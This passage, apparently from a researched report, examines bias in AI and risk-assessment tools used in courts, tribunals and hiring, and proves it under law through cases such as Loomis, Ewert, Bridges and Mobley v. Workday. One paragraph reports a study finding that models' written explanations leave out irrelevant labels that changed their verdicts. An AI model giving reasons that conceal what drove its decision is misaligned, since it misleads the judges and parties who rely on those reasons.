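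The researchers then had a language model rate the remaining clues to estimate how well a reader could still guess whether the arrested person was white.

| Information in the report | AUC for guessing race within a county |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.82 |
| Without names, race and skin colour, as the law requires | 0.70 |
| Also without locations, hairstyle and eye colour, as the program does | 0.63 |
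| Only basics such as the alleged offence | 0.53 |

Following the law removes less than half of the clues to race, and removing locations as well helps a good deal. Walia and colleagues deliberately leave quotations in dialect unchanged, because a prosecutor needs the witness's own words. Their remedy therefore leaves dialect, the most persistent source of bias in language models, in place. It is not yet known whether hiding race makes charging decisions fairer. The team has finished a randomised trial but does not report the results in this study.

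A third approach takes the decision away from the model. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract facts from a case, such as the charge and the prior record, and let a fixed rule decide. For seven of nine models, decisions then changed less often when irrelevant details were altered. The share of decisions that changed fell from 5.5% to zero for Kimi K2.5 but rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 extracted the facts inconsistently. This method produces something like Cole's point sheet, which a lawyer can check but which doesn't account for his new job.

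Developers can also change the model itself. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the bias on several traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement was unreliable when it compared two tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead uses activation steering, a method much like the edit that nearly removed race and sex gaps in hiring tests. A court that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it or steer its activations.

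### Where a small bias matters most

Tribunals are more likely to use a model for a series of small tasks than for a verdict. Suppose software transcribes an applicant's evidence, translates it and then summarises it, and that each step loses a helpful fact in 5% of files from one group and 3% from another. After three steps, 14.3% of the first group's files and 8.7% of the second group's have lost at least one helpful fact. The gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 5.5, but a tribunal that tested each step separately might consider all three acceptable.

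In a translation or transcript, a model that turns dialect into standard English without flagging the change can alter the meaning, as when "she been married" becomes "she was married". A model that mistakes a dialect for anger might describe a frightened witness as hostile in a summary.

Bias in a model's decisions is hard to detect from the reasons it drafts, just as it was from models' written reasoning in the hiring tests. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models that compare and grade texts, and found that irrelevant labels, such as a text's source, often changed the verdict without being mentioned in the explanation. Ethnicity labels had little effect, however, and the texts were not court cases. If a judge decides a case before seeing the draft, the draft can't influence the result, although its wording may still be unfair to a party.

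A small bias probably does the most damage when a model assesses credibility. Many asylum claims depend mainly on the applicant's own account, and no document can show whether the model's assessment is right. Suppose a tribunal accepts accounts with a credibility score of at least 50 out of 100, and a model deducts 3 points for a dialect. A speaker of that dialect who would have scored 90 is still accepted, but those who would have scored 50, 51 or 52 are refused. If 2% of the dialect's speakers would have received each of these scores, 6% of them are refused because of the bias.

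Kondapally and colleagues found a larger dialect bias in side-by-side comparisons than in judgments of single statements. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, a tribunal might naturally give a model both accounts and ask which is more believable. If it had tested the model on only one statement at a time, it could underestimate the bias.

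## Can the people affected prove the bias?

A tenant who loses such a dispute may suspect that the model marked him down for his dialect. To prove it, he needs evidence that only the tribunal or the model's supplier has. So far, people who challenge tools in the justice system have had more success showing that a public body never checked its tool than showing that the tool discriminated.

### What a claimant has to show

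Most claims about risk scores and hiring software concern indirect discrimination. To prove it under American employment law, the claimant must show a significant disparate impact on a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the impact. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these steps in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), in a case against the software company Workday. To defend the practice in a race or sex case, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In an age case, the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

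AI makes each step harder. A rejected applicant knows only her own outcome, but to show a disparity she needs the outcomes of all applicants, broken down by group. Many employers don't record which group each applicant belongs to. She also may not know whether a skills score, a screening question or a recruiter ruled her out. Even if she can show that older applicants did worse after an employer started using a tool, the employer may have changed its preferences at the same time. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, add that people who obtain a tool's code or data often lack the expertise or money to analyse them.

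British law makes the last step easier. The Home Office used to promote only staff who had passed a test, which ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often than others, for reasons nobody knew. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. This rule helps claimants challenge opaque software, because if they can prove a gap, they need not find the proxy behind it. They still need the figures, and the employer can still justify the test.

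When many employers use one product, the data from any one of them may cover too few applicants to prove bias. For example, a tool might be equally biased against older applicants at ten employers, each with 100 younger and 100 older applicants.

| | Younger applicants invited | Older applicants invited | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | About 10% |
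| All ten employers | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | Less than one in a million |

An applicant who sued one employer would probably fail to show a significant disparity, even though the combined data from all ten employers leave almost no doubt that there is one. But pooling data can create a gap between age groups even when no employer treats them differently. Suppose one employer invites 10% of its applicants and another invites 40%, whatever their age. If 800 of 1,000 older people apply to the first and 800 of 1,000 younger people apply to the second, with the rest applying to the other employer, 16% of the older people get an invitation, compared with 34% of the younger ones. An expert therefore has to compare people who applied for the same job and then combine the results, which requires records from every employer.

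### Loomis: a score with hidden weights

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), from the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing contained a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

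Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept the weights secret, that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that Loomis had seen a list of 21 questions and answers about his record and could have corrected any mistakes.

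That right is useful because correcting a wrong answer can change a defendant's score. If a clerk wrongly recorded a missed hearing for Adam Cole, correcting it would take 2 points off his score and remove the "high risk" flag. But checking the answers can't show whether a missed hearing deserves 2 points, or whether it predicts reoffending equally well for every group. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used his sex. The state said the tool only compared him with other men, while he believed it counted being male as a risk factor. The court did not settle this. It upheld the use of sex because it thought a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women.

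The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that

- the company has kept the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
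- nobody has validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

The warning about minorities, which draws partly on ProPublica's study, is hard to act on. It gives no estimate of how much too high a Black defendant's score might be, so a judge can only ignore the warning or guess at a correction. The judge who sentenced Loomis had read that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone, and he still cited them.

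The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. A defendant can hardly disprove such a statement, and the judge may not know whether it is true. However, Loomis did not argue that the other reasons for his sentence were too weak to support it.

The court did not decide whether COMPAS discriminates by race. Loomis did not argue that it did, and he brought no claim under the constitution's equal protection clause. The judges were also poorly placed to assess the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining it, but the court refused, over her dissent.

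### Ewert: the missing research

In Canada, the prisoner Jeffrey Ewert won part of his case over five assessment tools without showing that they were wrong about him. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences. The prison service used the tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, and considered results from some of them when deciding his security level, temporary absences and whether to recommend parole. The tools' developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. When Ewert complained in 2000, the service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an outside opinion, but never did.

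His expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people but could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate. An expert for the government testified that the tools were valid, but the trial judge gave this evidence little weight.

Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers test scores and that the service had breached it. Ewert had to show that the service had reason to doubt the scores and had not taken reasonable steps to check them, but he did not have to prove that they were inaccurate. To keep using the tests, the service would have to research how well they worked for Indigenous prisoners, and might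 then have to adjust them or stop using them for this group. The two dissenting judges thought the duty required only accurate records.

All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claim to equality because no evidence showed that the tools overestimated the risk from Indigenous prisoners. The same lack of research helped him under the other law, because the result depends on who has the duty to measure a tool's bias when nobody has done so.

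The court declared that the service had broken the law, but left every decision about Ewert in place. He would have to bring a new case to challenge any of them, 18 years after his first complaint.

### Bridges: a police force that did not ask

South Wales Police began scanning faces at public events in 2017 and comparing them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice. He was not on the watchlist, and nobody claimed that the software had misidentified him. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal still upheld three of his five grounds of appeal. Two concerned privacy and data protection, and the third concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider the need to eliminate discrimination.

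The lower court had ruled against him on this point because he had no specific evidence that the force's software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. Maxwell and Tomlinson describe the three defences that failed.

First, an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that the force could not learn from this whether the software was biased, and that people make mistakes too.

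Second, the force's own analysis measured the share of alerts that were false. The judges pointed out that the force also needed to count everyone the cameras had scanned. The invented figures below show why.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 40 | 20 |
| False alerts | 20 | 10 |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 50% | 50% |
| False alerts as a share of faces scanned | 0.2% | 1% |

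The software treats both groups alike by the force's measure, but a Black passer-by is five times as likely to trigger a false alert. In the force's real data, 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. The force attributed this difference to two women on the watchlist whose "generic features" produced many matches, and concluded that there was no bias.

Third, a senior employee of the supplier said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but refused to give details for commercial reasons. The court held that the force could not pass its duty on to a supplier.

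The ruling did not establish that the software was biased, and the judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. The equality duty also concerns only the enquiry, so a force that tested its software properly, found a gap between groups and considered it seriously might be able to keep using it. But the test results could then support a claim of indirect discrimination. For example, the published results of the 2025 laboratory test of searches in the national police database include the kind of figures by race and sex that Bridges never had.

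Maxwell and Tomlinson see a trend towards making governments prove that their tools are safe. They also cite a Dutch case about SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud. The government would not reveal how the system worked, so the court could not tell how great the risk of discrimination was. The court counted this uncertainty against the government when it ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life. It is less clear what a court would do about a new kind of tool if the claimant, unlike Bridges, couldn't point to known bias in similar products.

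This protection has a gap for parties to court cases, because Britain's equality duty does not apply to judicial functions. If a tribunal's transcription software makes more errors on some accents, a party could probably use the duty against the ministry that bought the software, but not against a judge who relied on the transcript. The party would have to appeal the judge's decision instead.

### Mobley v. Workday: allegations so far

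The most important American case on hiring software has not gone to trial. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's AI discriminates by race, age and disability, and that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the company's software and got none. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, in June 2021. The EEOC dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued on 21 February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

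Workday's main defence was that it doesn't hire anyone. Law and the Workplace's *AI bias lawsuit against Workday reaches next stage* (2025) reports that in July 2024 the court held that a software company can be liable as an "agent" of the employers, because they had allegedly handed it part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting applicants. Workday would not be liable if its software only carried out an employer's own instructions, like a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by age. At that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

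On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over since September 2020 whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, did not justify leaving the people affected uninformed. She required only plausible allegations that the applicants had faced the same system. Under a notice plan from August 2025, only people who had applied to an employer with the AI features switched on could belong to the group (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

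In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that claims under California law could proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. The ruling did not approve a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. The applicants were still seeking one in September, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

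On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age group, which by then had more than 15,000 members. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people. It says it sells three separate features, built by two companies on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says the data the applicants obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, and that the expert would not give an opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

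The lack of ages would be a serious problem at trial, but there may be a way round it. In her 2025 order, Lin suggested using graduation year or work experience to identify older applicants who should receive notice of the case. An expert could try the same for the statistics, in effect using a proxy to look for discrimination. The mistakes would tend to hide a gap. If the two age groups are equally large and the method puts a share e of each into the wrong one,

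measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of people were put in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like 8. A gap that appeared despite such errors would still be good evidence, provided that the errors were unrelated to who gets rejected.

Workday also says that members of the group report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is sensible, but rejected people's accounts can't show whether the software made a difference. An expert would need to know how often younger and older applicants succeeded at both kinds of employer. If the gap in success rates was 4 percentage points without the software and 8 with it, the software might account for the difference, unless the employers that chose it were already stricter with older people. Figures from before and after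 each employer switched it on would help rule that out.

If Workday succeeds, the 15,000 people will have to sue one by one (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Each could in principle rely on the same pooled statistics, but few could afford the analysis over a single job application.

### American law is moving in both directions

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed, and had cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. People can still sue, because a presidential order cannot repeal a statute, and Lin allowed the collective action about three weeks after the order.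 But the EEOC can demand records from an employer before anyone goes to court, and without its help applicants have to sue first and hope to obtain the data afterwards.

Some states and cities have taken the opposite approach. Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut law, SB 5, has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest such rule in any state. The applicant still has to prove that discrimination took place.

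New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to solving the problem of evidence. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by race and sex every year. They must also publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not require figures on age or disability, so it would not have supplied the data that Mobley's age claim lacks. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that auditors had found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city's own review had found one problem.

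Criminal defendants face a higher barrier, because the US Constitution generally forbids only intentional discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row relied on a study which found that killers of white people in Georgia were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black people. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid, but held that its findings did not prove that anyone had intended to discriminate in his case, and upheld his sentence.

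California rejected this approach in its Racial Justice Act of 2020. A defendant there can challenge a sentence by showing that it was longer than those of similar defendants convicted of the same offence, and that people of his race in the county get longer sentences for that offence more often than others do. He does not have to prove intent. The judge may consider statistical significance but does not have to require it. If 12 of 20 Black defendants and 12 of 30 white defendants in a small county went to prison for the same offence, the gap of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but it could still count alongside other evidence. A defendant with good cause can also ask the court to order the prosecution to hand over relevant records.

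The Act could help a defendant who suspects that a risk assessment tool is biased, because he can point to racial gaps in sentences without explaining the score. The prosecution might answer that Black defendants' higher scores are a race-neutral reason for the gap. But the Act excludes reasons influenced by systemic racial bias, and it requires judges to consider whether biased policing has affected the data. A California court could therefore have to decide how well arrest records measure offending. The Act covers charges, convictions and sentences, so it would not directly help Adam Cole challenge his pretrial detention.

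### What a party would need

Cole knows that the court used a score, but someone whose file was summarised by a language model may never find out that a model was used. Workday argues that most of the 15,000 people cannot show that its AI scored them, which suggests how much it can matter to know whether a tool was used. A useful notice would give the tool's name and version, describe what it did in the case, and reach the party while they can still respond.

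The party would then need test results for people like him, from the place where the court uses the tool. The results should cover false positives, false negatives and calibration, and state how many people from each group took part, since a small test can miss a large gap. The court or agency is much better placed than the party to commission this test. In *Ewert* and *Bridges*, the courts faulted public bodies for failing to make these checks, but each court relied on a statute that may have no equivalent elsewhere. The EU AI Act's duties on representative data do not apply yet.

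The information Cole needs depends on the tool. For a point sheet, he needs his five answers and their weights. For a language model, he would need the output and the exact text the model received, including any instructions from court staff. Even if the weights are secret, a court could appoint an expert to run counterfactual tests on the file, repeated often enough to allow for random variation, if the supplier has kept the version of the system that the court used.

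Proving bias does little for someone if the decision against them stands, as it did for Ewert. The most direct remedy is for another judge to decide the case again from the full file, without seeing the score or the summary. The party would then not have to prove discrimination. Loomis, by contrast, got only the original judge's assurance that the score had made no difference.

This would be expensive if everyone could demand it. A tribunal could limit it to cases where the tool might have affected the result and the party has some reason to doubt the tool, much like the test in *Ewert*. A party who did not know about the tool, or had no lawyer to raise the point, would still miss out. If other judges retook a random sample of decisions, as in the trial suggested for immigration tribunals, they could find a problem with the tool even if none of these people sued.
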